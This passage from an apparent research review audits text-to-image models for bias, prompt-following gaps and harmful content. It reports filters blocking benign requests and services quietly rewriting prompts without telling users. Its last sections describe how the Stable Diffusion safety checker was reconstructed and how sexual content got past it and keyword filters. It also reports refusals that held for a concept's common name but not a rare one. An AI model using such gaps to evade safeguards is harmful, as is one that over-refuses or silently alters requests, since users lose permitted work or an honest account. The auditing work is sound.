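To measure co-occurrence for a category such as "sailor" or "homeowner", the researchers collected every caption that contained the word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated the women's share. They did this for about 2,600 categories with at least 100 captions each. Then they generated pictures of each category with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, aiming for 100 that showed exactly one person of recognisable gender. CLIP doesn't draw pictures, so for CLIP they measured whether a category's text vector was closer to pictures of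 women or of men. Finally, they fitted a straight line:

$$m(c) \approx a + b\,d(c)$$

Here d(c) is the share of women in the training images for category c, and m(c) is the model's lean towards women for that category. The fit had an R² of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4. For CLIP, R² ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, depending on which pictures represented women and men. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence in the data linearly predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in these models.

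That R² is the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for, and it doesn't depend on how large the model's bias is. If the training images for three jobs were 40%, 50% and 60% women, and the model's images were 30%, 50% and 70% women, R² would be 1 even though the model had doubled the imbalance. An auditor can conclude that co-occurrence is a good guide to which categories a model will skew, and in which direction.

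The result is also only a correlation. The model can't have caused the pattern in its training data, but the association could come from something else in the same images, such as clothing or setting, rather than from direct co-occurrence. Only training a model on altered data would separate these explanations. The Stable Diffusion models also learned from parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that the researchers expect to have a similar mix of concepts.

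About a third of the variation remains unexplained. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that indirect links may account for some of the rest. For example, if "welder" often appears alongside "helmet", and "helmet" alongside men, a model could learn to draw welders as men even from captions that never mention the two together. The training procedure may also contribute. Some of the remainder is probably noise, because each of the model's shares comes from only about 100 pictures.

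The same test was inconclusive for race, because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't white. White people made up about 28% of the boxes, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, and more than half of the boxes had no clear label. A category with 100 captions and a typical mix of people would have around seven images of Black people and fewer of most other groups. The labels are also less certain. The classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement was high (0.64 and 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

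The data still contains racial associations. Among images whose captions contained crime-related words, the share of people labelled Middle Eastern was about three times their share of the whole dataset, and the share labelled Black was one and a half times theirs. The study couldn't establish how closely the models follow these patterns.

### When a mismatch looks like amplification

Whether models exaggerate the imbalances in their data is a separate question, and an older study shows how easily the comparison goes wrong. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared training images with pictures from Stable Diffusion for 62 occupations. For each occupation they calculated

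$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T is the percentage in the training images. If 25% of the training images of engineers show women, but only 10% of the generated ones do, A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. With training images chosen simply because their captions mentioned the occupation, the average amplification was 12.57 points.

However, nearly 60% of the captions included the person's gender, while none of the prompts did. Gender words were also more common when the person's gender was unusual for the job. They appeared in the captions of 68% of the images of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. Suppose that 20 out of 100 mechanics in the training images are women. Excluding the images with gender words in their captions would leave about 6 women and 56 men, so the women's share would fall from 20% to about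 10%. A model that drew 10% women for the prompt "a mechanic" would therefore appear to amplify the bias, even though it was only reproducing the share of women among training images captioned without gender words.

Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions and prompts that were more alike:

| Training captions | Prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
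| Any that mention the occupation | Four short templates | 12.57 |
| Only those without gender words | Four short templates | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | Four short templates | 6.76 |
| Most similar, without gender words | Four short templates | 4.35 |
| Any that mention the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 |

The 0.68 figure understates amplification because it includes captions that state a gender, which largely determine the gender in the image. Amplification was 2.05 points for captions without gender words, which is the fairer estimate.

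Some amplification remains unexplained. Even in the closest comparison with the short templates, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" someone in an occupation and 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of" them, so other differences in wording probably matter too. The text encoder could also add bias, but the researchers couldn't measure its contribution because CLIP's training data isn't public. They also excluded occupations for which the data and the model were biased in opposite directions.

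Researchers should compare a model's output with training captions that resemble the prompts before concluding that the model amplifies anything. The LAION-400M study counted all captions, including those that state a gender, so the same mismatch between prompts and captions may account for some of its unexplained variation. People who type short prompts receive the more skewed pictures whichever explanation is right.

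### Breaking a concept into weighted words

Statistics about the data can't show how a model represents an association internally. An early attempt to look inside was Conceptor, which Chefer, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *The Hidden Language of Diffusion Models*, used to describe a concept in Stable Diffusion as a weighted mixture of other words. It works as follows:

1. Generate 100 pictures of the concept, for example with the prompt "a photo of a professor".
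2. Train a small network that gives each of the roughly 50,000 words and word fragments in the text encoder's vocabulary a weight of zero or more.
3. Add up the weighted word vectors to make an artificial word, and put it in the prompt in place of "professor".
4. Adjust the small network until the model, given the artificial word, can remove noise from the 100 pictures as accurately as possible.
5. Keep the 50 words with the largest weights.

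The result is

$$w^* = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \alpha_i w_i$$

where w_i is the vector for a word and α_i is its weight. A second term in the training objective penalises any difference in direction between this sum and the sum over the full vocabulary, so that the 50 words capture most of the concept.

Chefer and colleagues tried this on 188 concepts. Pictures made with the artificial word were close to the originals, with an FID (a standard measure of distance) of 9.8, compared with 7.1 between two sets of original pictures. The leading words were also fairly stable, with 72–80% of the top ten staying the same across three different training sets and starting points. Some decompositions contained stereotypes, such as "wife" and "girl" for a secretary, or "obese" for an opera singer.

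The researchers then changed the mixture while keeping the same starting noise. In a picture of a professor, changing the weight of "nerdy" affected his baldness, glasses and suit, and the library behind him. In one picture of a painter, removing "Monet" from the mixture made the painting disappear, although the original prompt hadn't mentioned Monet. Both changes are interventions, and they concern associations because the pictures contain things that the prompts didn't name.

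But these experiments alter the artificial word, not the model's own processing of "professor". Two different mixtures might produce similar pictures, so the experiment shows that "nerdy" is one way to get the glasses, but not that the model normally gets them that way. The published examples are also individual pictures, with no count of how often a change had the expected effect. A word's influence depends on the other words in the mixture. "Link" produces a video game character on its own but adds a solid span in the mixture for "bridge", so an auditor should be wary of judging words by their ordinary meaning. "Jews" appeared in the mixture for "journalist" with no obvious counterpart in the pictures. Chefer and colleagues treat this as a hidden bias, but confirming it would require an intervention that visibly changed the pictures.

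### Tying words to regions

Attention maps show which parts of a picture each word of the prompt is connected to. When Tang and colleagues made these as heat maps, people rated the maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

The maps also help to diagnose failures. In the experiment with pairs of objects, the maps of similar objects (such as a giraffe and a zebra) overlapped by 47% on average and those of dissimilar objects by 23%. Both objects appeared in 72–78% of the pictures when the overlap was low, but in only 10–36% when it was high. The overlap may cause the failure, but it could equally be a symptom, since if a picture contains only one animal, the maps for both words can only fall on that animal. The test with the rusty shovel is better evidence of causation, because the researchers changed one word and the background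 changed with it.

A more basic difficulty for an audit of associations is that these maps cover only words in the prompt, and the concept to be explained is usually one that the prompt didn't mention. Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptAttention*, solved this for Flux, a newer model that processes words and image patches together. They insert extra words, such as "sky" or "dragon", that can read information from the picture while the picture ignores them. At each layer, they compare the output vector of each patch with that of each extra word:

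$$\phi = \text{softmax}(o_x o_c^{T})$$

where o_x holds the vectors for the patches and o_c those for the extra words. Averaging over layers gives a map for each word. On 4,276 photographs of single objects, the maps overlapped with human outlines by 71%, compared with 65% for the method of Tang and colleagues on Stable Diffusion XL and 60% for Flux's ordinary attention weights. On photographs with several kinds of objects, the figures were 51%, 11% and 27%.

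Adding an extra word can't change the picture, which makes the method convenient but also means that the maps can't test what caused a feature to appear. An auditor can conclude from them that the model represents a waistcoat in a certain region, but not that the word "monkey" put it there. The choice of extra words also matters, because the scores for each patch add up to one. If the auditor supplies only "waistcoat" and "sky", one of them will score higher even where neither fits.

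Tang and colleagues' maps combine all the attention heads in each layer, where each head is a separate set of attention weights. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) uses only the heads that respond most to the concept in question.

### Separating internal features

At each step and position, a layer of the image generator produces a list of numbers called an activation. Single numbers in this list seldom correspond to anything recognisable, because models seem to pack many concepts into the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to unpack them. It turns the activation x into a much longer list z in which only a few entries are active, and then reconstructs x from z:

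$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl(W_{enc}(x-b)\bigr), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is the direction in which that feature shifts the activation. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they have to work out what each feature represents after training.

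Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, did this with a score. For feature i and concept c it is

$$\text{score}(i,c) = \frac{\mu_i(c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(c)} - \frac{\mu_i(\neg c)}{\sum_j \mu_j(\neg c)}$$

where μ_i(c) is the feature's average activity in pictures with the concept and μ_i(¬c) is its average activity in pictures without it. A feature that is active everywhere scores near zero. On average, just 1.9 features per object were enough for a simple classifier to recognise the object at most steps of generation. Heat maps looked right too, with the butterfly features active on the butterfly whatever the background.

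This evidence is all correlational. The researchers also found that the same number of randomly chosen features identified objects well above chance, so an auditor learns little just from finding a feature that correlates with a concept.

### Changing features to see what happens

Cywiński and Deja then multiplied the selected features by a negative number during generation, left the other features unchanged, and passed the altered activation to the next layer. When they targeted an artistic style, a classifier no longer recognised that style in 96.8% of the pictures, but still recognised other styles in 98.7% and the objects in 98.1%. The method removed objects less reliably and affected other content more. The classifier no longer recognised the targeted object in 84.2% of the pictures, and it still recognised other objects in only 90.1% and the styles in 76.8%.

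This is good evidence that the features influence the concepts they correlate with. The negative number pushes the picture away from the concept, which is a stronger intervention than switching a feature off. So the experiment shows that the features can remove a style, but not that the model normally relies on them to produce it. The test conditions were also favourable, because the model had received extra training on the same 50 styles and 20 objects used in the test.

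The effect of an intervention depends on when during generation it is made. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained separate autoencoders for the beginning, middle and end of generation in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Features from the first step, when the picture still looks like noise, already predicted roughly where objects would end up. To test whether these features also determined the layout, they strengthened an object's features in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. For the prompt "An apple in a basket", the apples moved to the chosen quarter. Interventions could change layout early in the process and style in the middle, but late ones changed only fine texture. An auditor who tests a layout feature at the end of generation would find no effect and might wrongly dismiss it.

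The prompt matters in a similar way. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained autoencoders on Flux and found that strengthening a feature often had the effect that its most typical images suggested. A feature for anime style changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Suppressing features worked less well, removing only small details and requiring more complex prompts. This is an obstacle for audits, because the natural way to test an unwanted association is to suppress it.

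Some evidence suggests that features aren't specific to one model. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL, and found that the autoencoders also worked on the ordinary version without further training. But the two models are closely related, so this doesn't show that features carry over to a model with a different design.

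Later work has tried to make features easier to interpret. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) follow each feature across the whole generation process and represent only what a layer adds at each stage, leaving out what the previous stage predicts. To test this, they switched the prompt at a chosen point during generation and found that the features that changed most revealed when the switch happened. This is a useful check because the researchers knew the right answer in advance.

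In the same paper, the autoencoder's features reconstructed 47% of the variance in the original activations, and a more conventional design reconstructed 58%. An association could lie in the part that neither captures, so the model may represent a concept even if an auditor finds no feature for it.

A concept may also be spread over many features, or several concepts may share one. *SAEmnesia* (2025) describes this problem in diffusion models and trains autoencoders with concept labels to obtain clearer features. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that pushes the activity patterns of different concepts apart. Clearer features should make it easier to change one concept without affecting others. But someone has to choose the concepts beforehand, so in an audit these methods are better suited to examining a suspected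 association than to searching for unknown ones.

### Testing an association

Most of these experiments test whether a feature for one concept controls that same concept, but an association involves two concepts. Suppose an auditor suppresses a "woman" feature and the model then draws fewer female nurses. This shows that the feature affects gender, as expected, but not whether the word "nurse" activates it.

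A better test starts by comparing the feature's activity for "a nurse" with its activity for other occupations, using the same starting noise. The auditor then suppresses the feature and counts how many of a few hundred pictures show women and how many still show nurses. Repeating this with random features of similar strength checks whether any disturbance would have the same effect. If the share of pictures showing women fell from 99% to 60%, the nurses remained recognisable and suppressing the random features had little effect, the auditor could reasonably conclude that the feature carries part of the association, at least for that model and those prompts.

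Intervening at different points in a model can help locate the source of an association. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trains an autoencoder on Stable Diffusion's text encoder and strengthens features there, before the image generator receives the prompt. If "nurse" already activates a gender feature in the text encoder, and suppressing that feature balances the pictures, then the association passes through the encoder, and changing only the image generator would treat it downstream. If suppressing the feature has no effect, the generator is the more likely source, though the encoder might hold the association in features the autoencoder missed.

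## What users ask for and what they receive

Users of a text-to-image model can compare the picture with the prompt, even though they can't see the model's text encoder or training data. The picture may contain something the prompt didn't mention (added content), lack something it did mention (missing content), or show one thing where the user meant another (replaced content). Counting these mismatches separately helps because they often have different causes. The hallucination score that Vice and colleagues use doesn't separate them.

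### Detecting each kind of gap

Missing content is the easiest to detect because an auditor can check the pictures against the prompt. Added content is harder to detect because every picture includes things the prompt didn't mention, and nobody can list all the possibilities in advance. An auditor has to record everything in the pictures and then compare prompts. If wheelchairs appear in 95 of 100 pictures for a prompt containing the word "disability" and in none for the same prompt without it, the word caused the model to add them. When content is replaced, the requested thing is missing and the same substitute appears in picture after picture. Someone usually has to look at the pictures to confirm that one replaced the other.

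*Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) includes part of this distinction in its grading scheme for four commercial systems. For each picture, one language model wrote a weighted list of the prompt's requirements and a second list of errors the system might have added. A different model then judged every item and gave each failure one of eleven codes, including one for requested elements that are missing and another for elements the system added without being asked.

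The judge had no code for replacement, so when FLUX.2 received a prompt for a mailbox shaped like a car and drew an ordinary mailbox on wheels, the judge recorded a missing element. It also marked the address on the mailbox as both exactly right and garbled. Without the "garbled" verdict, the picture would have scored 61 out of 100 instead of 50. With only 48 prompts in the study, errors like this could easily account for the 2.5-point gap between the two leading systems.

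Other methods look for additions that an object detector would miss. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a vision-language model to answer four yes/no questions about unrequested visual styles for every test image. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) uses a search program to look for concepts that would make the prompt match the generated pictures better. These concepts are candidates for what the model added.

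### Disability

*They only care to show us the wheelchair* (Mack, 2024) reports on eight focus groups in which 25 people with disabilities discussed generated images. The models repeatedly drew "reductive archetypes" of different disabilities, and participants worried about seeing society's stereotypes reproduced. Participants also found that getting a reasonable variety of pictures depended on skilful prompting. People in a focus group can explain what is wrong with a picture, which a detector can't do, but focus groups aren't designed to measure how often a model draws such pictures.

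Abdel Magid and colleagues extended this study with counts, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 100 images for each of six prompts about disabilities and health conditions. For "a person with a disability", nearly all the images contained a wheelchair. For a limb difference, the images tended to show people in shorts, often with branch-like sticks that may have represented crutches. For a chronic illness, they often showed people in hospital beds with their faces covered.

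Most disabled people don't use wheelchairs. *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds* (Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff, 2026) cites US figures showing that 28.7% of adults have a disability and 12.2% have a mobility impairment. Even if everyone with a mobility impairment used a wheelchair, they would make up less than half of disabled adults.

Lichtenberg and colleagues also show that the association persists in newer models. They tested 17 models, including the closed-weight Nano Banana and GPT-Image-1-mini, with 352 prompts and 20 images per prompt. Most prompts named a setting or an activity, such as visiting a museum or reading a book. They sorted the images into ten clusters by appearance and captioned them automatically. "Wheelchair" was among the most common caption words in two clusters, and the published shares imply that these two held about 73% of the images for "disabled" and 81% of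 those for "mobility impaired". Older white women also appeared almost 20 times as often in images of mobility-impaired people as in images for the same prompts that mentioned no disability.

Lichtenberg and colleagues also used CLIP to score how well the images followed the prompt, and the stereotyped clusters, full of wheelchairs, scored highest. The clusters contain different mixtures of disabilities, so they aren't directly comparable, and CLIP may have learned the same association from its own training data. But a developer who used such scores to choose between versions of a model could end up with the more stereotyped one.

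### Sexual content in a preference dataset

Abdel Magid and colleagues also audited Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of prompts and images. Its creators built a web app in which people typed a prompt, saw two generated images and chose the better one. They used these choices to train PickScore, a model that predicts which images people will prefer. Other developers have since used PickScore to evaluate text-to-image models and to rank images when improving those models.

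The auditors drew ten random samples of 1,000 entries from the training data. From each entry they kept the image the user had preferred, or one at random if the user had called a tie. They ran a detector on these images and looked at which concepts appeared with people. Sexualised concepts appeared in the results for women and girls, and the auditors also found examples with men and boys. They traced some of the images to their prompts, several of which only described a person's appearance and asked for nothing sexual. The auditors also identified CSAM among the images. They sent the dataset's creators the identifiers of the suspect entries, and the creators promptly took the dataset offline.

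The creators had already filtered the dataset with a list of forbidden keywords. The filter checked only the prompts, so it could not catch sexual content that the image model had added in response to harmless words. A longer list wouldn't have solved this, because blocking the words that triggered such content would have meant blocking ordinary descriptions of women. The filter also missed some prompts that did ask for harmful material, which the auditors found in the dataset.

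Such images do more damage in a preference dataset than in a collection of pictures, because each entry trains the score to rate the chosen image above the rejected one. If the chosen image is sexualised and the prompt wasn't, this training can make the score favour additions of that kind, and developers who tune a model to do well on the score may then strengthen them. A choice trains the score in the same way even if the user disliked both images. Some users may have picked the less objectionable of two bad pictures, because the app showed a new image only after they had ranked the current pair or changed the prompt.

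The audit is good evidence that the dataset contained this material and that the filter missed it. It is weaker evidence of how common the material was, because the detector's labels contain errors and the auditors traced only some of the images. They also didn't test whether PickScore gives sexualised images higher scores.

### Harmful images from harmless wording

The Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues published with their Safe Latent Diffusion method, contains the 4,703 user-written prompts mentioned earlier. They searched a public gallery of generated images for 26 keywords related to harmful content and took the prompts behind up to 250 of the top images for each keyword. The search matched keywords to the images rather than to the wording of the prompts, which helps to explain why only about 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic.

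Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated ten images per prompt with no safeguards. Overall, 39% of the images were inappropriate, ranging from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking content. Blocking the roughly 70 toxic prompts would have lowered the overall share only to about 38%, even if every image from them had been inappropriate.

These figures describe a 2022 model without the protections a commercial service would add. The closest recent figure is roughly 1.1%, from OpenAI's adversarial tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5 with all safeguards in place. The prompts, definition of harm and counting method all differ, so the drop from 39% to 1.1% doesn't measure progress. It also can't show how much of any improvement comes from the image model and how much from the checks around it.

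A smaller experiment in the same paper connects unrequested nudity to the training data. For each of 50 countries, Schramowski and colleagues looked up the 100 training images closest to a short, ambiguous phrase that combined the nationality with a neutral reference to the body. Explicit nudity appeared in 90% of the images for Japan, compared with an average of 22% across the countries. They then generated 100 images from each phrase. On average, 35% of these contained explicit nudity, compared with over 75% for Japan. This is a correlation, like the gender statistics for LAION-400M, but the nudity the model added follows a pattern already in its training data.

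### Words with more than one meaning

Replaced content turned up in StableImageNet, a synthetic copy of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Its maker put each class name into the same short prompt and generated 100 images per class with Stable Diffusion 1.4. Researchers use such synthetic collections to train and test image classifiers, so classifiers trained on them learn the image model's errors.

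Abdel Magid and colleagues noticed that the concept "dreadlocks" appeared together with "beanie", "mask" and "ski", an odd combination for a set of object photographs. They investigated and found several classes in which the images were completely wrong. In ImageNet, a turnstile is a gate with rotating arms, but the model drew a band called Turnstile. A redbone is an American hound, but the model drew people. For "ski", it drew people with certain skin tones and hairstyles and left out the skis. A test that checked only for harmful content would have passed many of these images.

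The auditors write that a vague prompt or a poor model could be to blame. The prompts probably contributed, because they used the class name without an article, and "a photo of turnstile" reads more like a request for something named Turnstile than for a gate. Generating the class again with "a turnstile gate at a station entrance" would help show which explanation is right. If gates appeared, the model could generate turnstiles but had used the wrong meaning for the original prompt. A vague prompt hardly explains the results for "ski", whose ordinary meaning is clear.

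### How well current models follow prompts

On simple requests, missing content has become much less common. The best scores on GenEval, which tests whether a picture contains the right objects, colours, counts and positions, have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026, *GenOlympiad*). Many of the remaining failures may be scoring errors. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's detector had failed and rated 190 of them as meeting the prompt. The images all came from one method and were rechecked by a model, but the result suggests that GenEval scores no longer distinguish the best models.

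Hu and colleagues wrote 801 prompts that they expected to be very hard, such as 23 dice whose faces add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. To check the pictures for most prompts, a vision-language model marks the relevant objects and an ordinary program counts or measures the marks. The strict score is the percentage of pictures that meet every requirement. Nano Banana Pro scored highest at 23.9%, while GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9% and the open-weight FLUX.2 dev scored 3.5%. Everyday requests will fail far less often, because the researchers chose these prompts for their difficulty.

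They also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts before GPT-Image-2.5 received them. The overall strict score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that require a calculation, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, probably because the language model could do the calculation and describe the result. On spatial problems, it fell from 18.4 to 12.5. The image model could evidently draw many of the requested scenes once the text described them explicitly, but the rewritten prompts didn't improve how it handled perspective. The rewriter's quality also matters, since a specialised model called PromptEnhancer-32B produced almost no overall gain.

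### Asking for something to be left out

Even strong models often draw what a prompt tells them to leave out. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested this with pairs of prompts, for example a road with an ambulance and the same road without one. Their Negation Sensitivity Index is

$$NSI = R^{+} - R^{-}$$

where R⁺ is how confident a set of detectors is that the ambulance appears when the prompt asks for it, and R⁻ is how confident they are when the prompt excludes it. If the values are 0.8 and 0.7, the index is 0.1. Zero means that the exclusion had no effect.

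Three open-weight models scored below 0.04. GPT-Image-1.5 and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09, and they still led when the researchers gave the open-weight models the same prompts. The index somewhat understates how well all five models do. In the open-weight tests the average R⁺ was about 0.64, so even a model that left out every excluded thing would have scored about 0.64. The results from two of the three detectors also barely changed between the prompts.

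People judged 600 pairs of images from FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. When a prompt excluded something, it was still visible in 87.3% of the images. In just 3 pairs, the content appeared only when the prompt excluded it. The models did somewhat better with a word of opposite meaning, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", than with "no" or "not".

A model can also pass a negation test without following the negation. It will nearly always satisfy "a cup that is not flying" by accident, because cups seldom fly, and it could satisfy "a non-wooden bench" by leaving out the bench. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, reduced both problems by choosing plausible attributes and requiring every named object to appear. Of the eleven model configurations they tested on 4,800 prompts, nine did worse on a single negative statement than on a single positive one. For colours, the average success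 rate fell from 85.0% for prompts like "a red cup" to 31.3% for prompts like "a non-red cup". Across all the tests, 41.5% of failed statements failed because the picture showed what the prompt had ruled out.

The colour result suggests that naming a colour makes a model more likely to use it, even when the prompt forbids it. If a model ignored the phrase "non-red", most of its cups would presumably come out in some other colour and pass, but the success rate was only 31.3%. A likely reason is that captions mostly describe what a picture contains, so the word "red" nearly always came with something red in training. Elfatairy and colleagues didn't test this directly by including prompts that named no colour, and some of the forbidden colours may have been the usual ones for the object, which could also explain the low rate.

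A user who asks for a street scene with no weapons may be more likely to get weapons than one who doesn't mention them. So when an image contains something the prompt excluded, auditors shouldn't assume that the user wanted it.

### Services that rewrite prompts

Many services have a language model process the prompt before or during image generation. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which describes an image model with a built-in rewriter, argues that people's requests are often too vague for an image model to use. For example, someone may write "add a title" without saying what the title is. It also warns that a rewriter that expands every prompt can invent details and drift from a request that was already clear. Its own rewriter is supposed to leave clear prompts essentially unchanged, so that rewriting "can only help and never hurt", but that is true only if the rewriter can reliably recognise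 a clear prompt.

Prompt rewriting complicates audits when nobody can turn it off. According to *Pixel is All You Need* (2026), the language model is always on in GPT-Image-2.5, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Nano-Banana-2.1. Alibaba's interface has a setting that turns rewriting on or off for several of its image models, and the researchers used it to compare results with and without rewriting, keeping the model, prompt and starting noise the same. An auditor could use the same setting to check whether the rewriter or the image model added something to a picture. If wheelchairs appeared in 60% of a model's pictures without rewriting and 90% with it, the rewriter would be responsible for the extra 30 percentage points.

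Rewriting prompts can also reduce stereotypes, for example by describing different kinds of people when the user hasn't specified any. The user then receives more varied pictures, but with details they didn't ask for. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the user would have objected.

### Weighing the explanations

An image could differ from what the user asked for because the prompt was vague, the model learned certain associations, the model understands language poorly, or the developers made a deliberate product choice. These explanations lead to different predictions, so the evidence can partly separate them.

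Vagueness can't explain why nearly every picture has a wheelchair. A prompt that doesn't describe a disability allows a wheelchair, but it also allows a hearing aid or a white cane, so if vagueness were the main cause, the additions should vary from picture to picture. A more detailed prompt should also remove them, but Lichtenberg and colleagues found that adding settings and activities brought only limited improvement. Vagueness better explains "turnstile", where the prompt has two reasonable readings and the model used one.

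Learned association explains the repetition. This explanation fits the nudity experiment particularly well, because the researchers could compare the model's pictures with its training images. It is also the most likely explanation for the wheelchairs, although neither disability study checked the training data. Users' expectations may reinforce such associations. In *Interface Support for Evaluating Disability Bias in AI-Generated Images* (Mack, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), participants prompting for images of disability wanted the subjects to "look" disabled, which sometimes perpetuated stereotypes. A preference score trained on such choices would probably be higher for images with wheelchairs.

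Weak language understanding accounts for much of the missing content and for the failures with negation. Rewriting hard prompts improved the results without any change to the image model, which supports this. But when Elfatairy and colleagues replaced Stable Diffusion 1.5's text encoder with one trained to handle negation, overall accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. This suggests that the image generator also has to learn how to handle "not red", though the evidence is weak because the two versions used different guidance settings. Learned association probably contributes too, if naming a colour is enough to make the model include it.

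Deliberate product choices are the hardest explanation to test from outside. They can't be the main reason for the wheelchairs, because the pattern appears in 15 openly available models from many developers and in two commercial ones, and no developer has an obvious motive for it. They may well explain why a commercial service returns a more polished or more diverse picture than the prompt implies. Outsiders can't confirm this when the language model that rewrites prompts can't be turned off, because they would need to run the same image model with and without the service's rewriting and tuning.

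## Refusing or rewriting a request

The filters around an image model check either the prompt or the finished picture. Checking the prompt avoids the computation needed to generate a picture, but it misses whatever the model adds by itself. Checking the picture can catch those additions, but it may be hard to tell from the picture alone what it is for. All of these filters sometimes block benign requests.

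### Checking the prompt

The simplest filter is a word list, which blocks any prompt containing a forbidden word. Word lists are fast, need little computing power and are easy to understand, but they ignore context, so a list that includes "blood" would block a poster for a blood drive. They also miss ordinarily worded prompts that produce harmful images, which is how sexual content got past the keyword filter in Pick-a-Pic.

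A text classifier scores the whole prompt instead. Developers train it on examples of harmful and benign text, and the service blocks any prompt that scores above a threshold. Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini's image generation lists the filter categories. The filters for vulgar language, toxic language and personal information apply only to the prompt, while those for sexual content, violence and hate also apply to the image.

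Classifiers can also overreact to a single word. In *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, a developer posting as mkcoder describes asking Google's Imagen 3 for a close-up of a man called John Smith in a sharp suit. The service blocked the request even though the developer had chosen the "block only high" setting. Google lists the error code as a celebrity detected in the prompt, so the name probably triggered the filter. This is one undated complaint, so it can't show how common such mistakes are.

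The most capable prompt filters are language models that judge a prompt against a written policy. OpenAI checks prompts this way for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026. The chat model can also refuse a request itself. OpenAI (2025) calls the chat model the "first line of defense" for GPT-4o's image generation, with separate classifiers behind it. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, found both kinds of refusal in commercial systems but no working safety filters in the open models it tested.

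A language model can still learn to refuse a word without learning to refuse the concept it names. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) trained models to refuse images of a harmless test concept. The models usually refused when the prompt used the concept's everyday name, but almost never when it used a rare one. Developers can't test for this failure unless they think of the rare name.

### Changing the request

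A service can also rewrite a risky prompt into a safer one. *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* (Pladet, 2024) studied this in DALL-E 3, an earlier OpenAI model that translated prompts into English and added detail. Pladet used an automatic tool to rate harmful language in the original and rewritten prompts. The rewritten prompts often scored as safer, except for Dutch prompts about violence.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found that Google's Nano Banana Pro quietly alters requests to produce safer pictures, while Seedream 4.5 either blocks a request or lets a highly toxic image through. On a benchmark of harmful prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. Both did badly on violence and disturbing content.

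Rewriting has a drawback that refusal rates don't measure. Users whose prompts are refused know it and can rephrase or go elsewhere, but users who receive a sanitised picture may think the model misunderstood them. A benchmark that counts only refusals will record that picture as a success. When the prompt is benign, the harm from rewriting is missing or replaced content.

### Comparing a picture with a fixed list

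Stable Diffusion came with a checker that looks only at the finished image. Its developers didn't document how it worked, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed it from the published code. CLIP turns the image into a vector, and the checker compares this vector with 17 fixed vectors that represent unsafe concepts. It blacks out the image if, for any concept i,

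$$\cos\bigl(f(x), u_i\bigr) > t_i - \delta$$

where f(x) is the vector for image x, u_i is the vector for the concept, and t_i is that concept's threshold. For most images δ is zero. It is positive when the image is close to one of three further "special care" concepts, which makes the checker stricter. Suppose that a threshold is 0.20 and δ is 0.01. An image with a similarity of 0.195 would normally pass, but the checker would block it if it also resembled a special care concept.

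The developers published the vectors without the words behind them, saying they wanted to spare users from explicit language. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or sexual content, and the three special care concepts are depictions of children.

Other harms pass because the checker only measures an image's distance to 17 points, and a violent image can be far from all of them. The special care rule doesn't help, because it only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts. When Pladet gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 explicit English prompts, the checker blocked 58% of the sexual ones and none of the violent ones. Rando and colleagues found that users could fairly easily get sexual content past it too.

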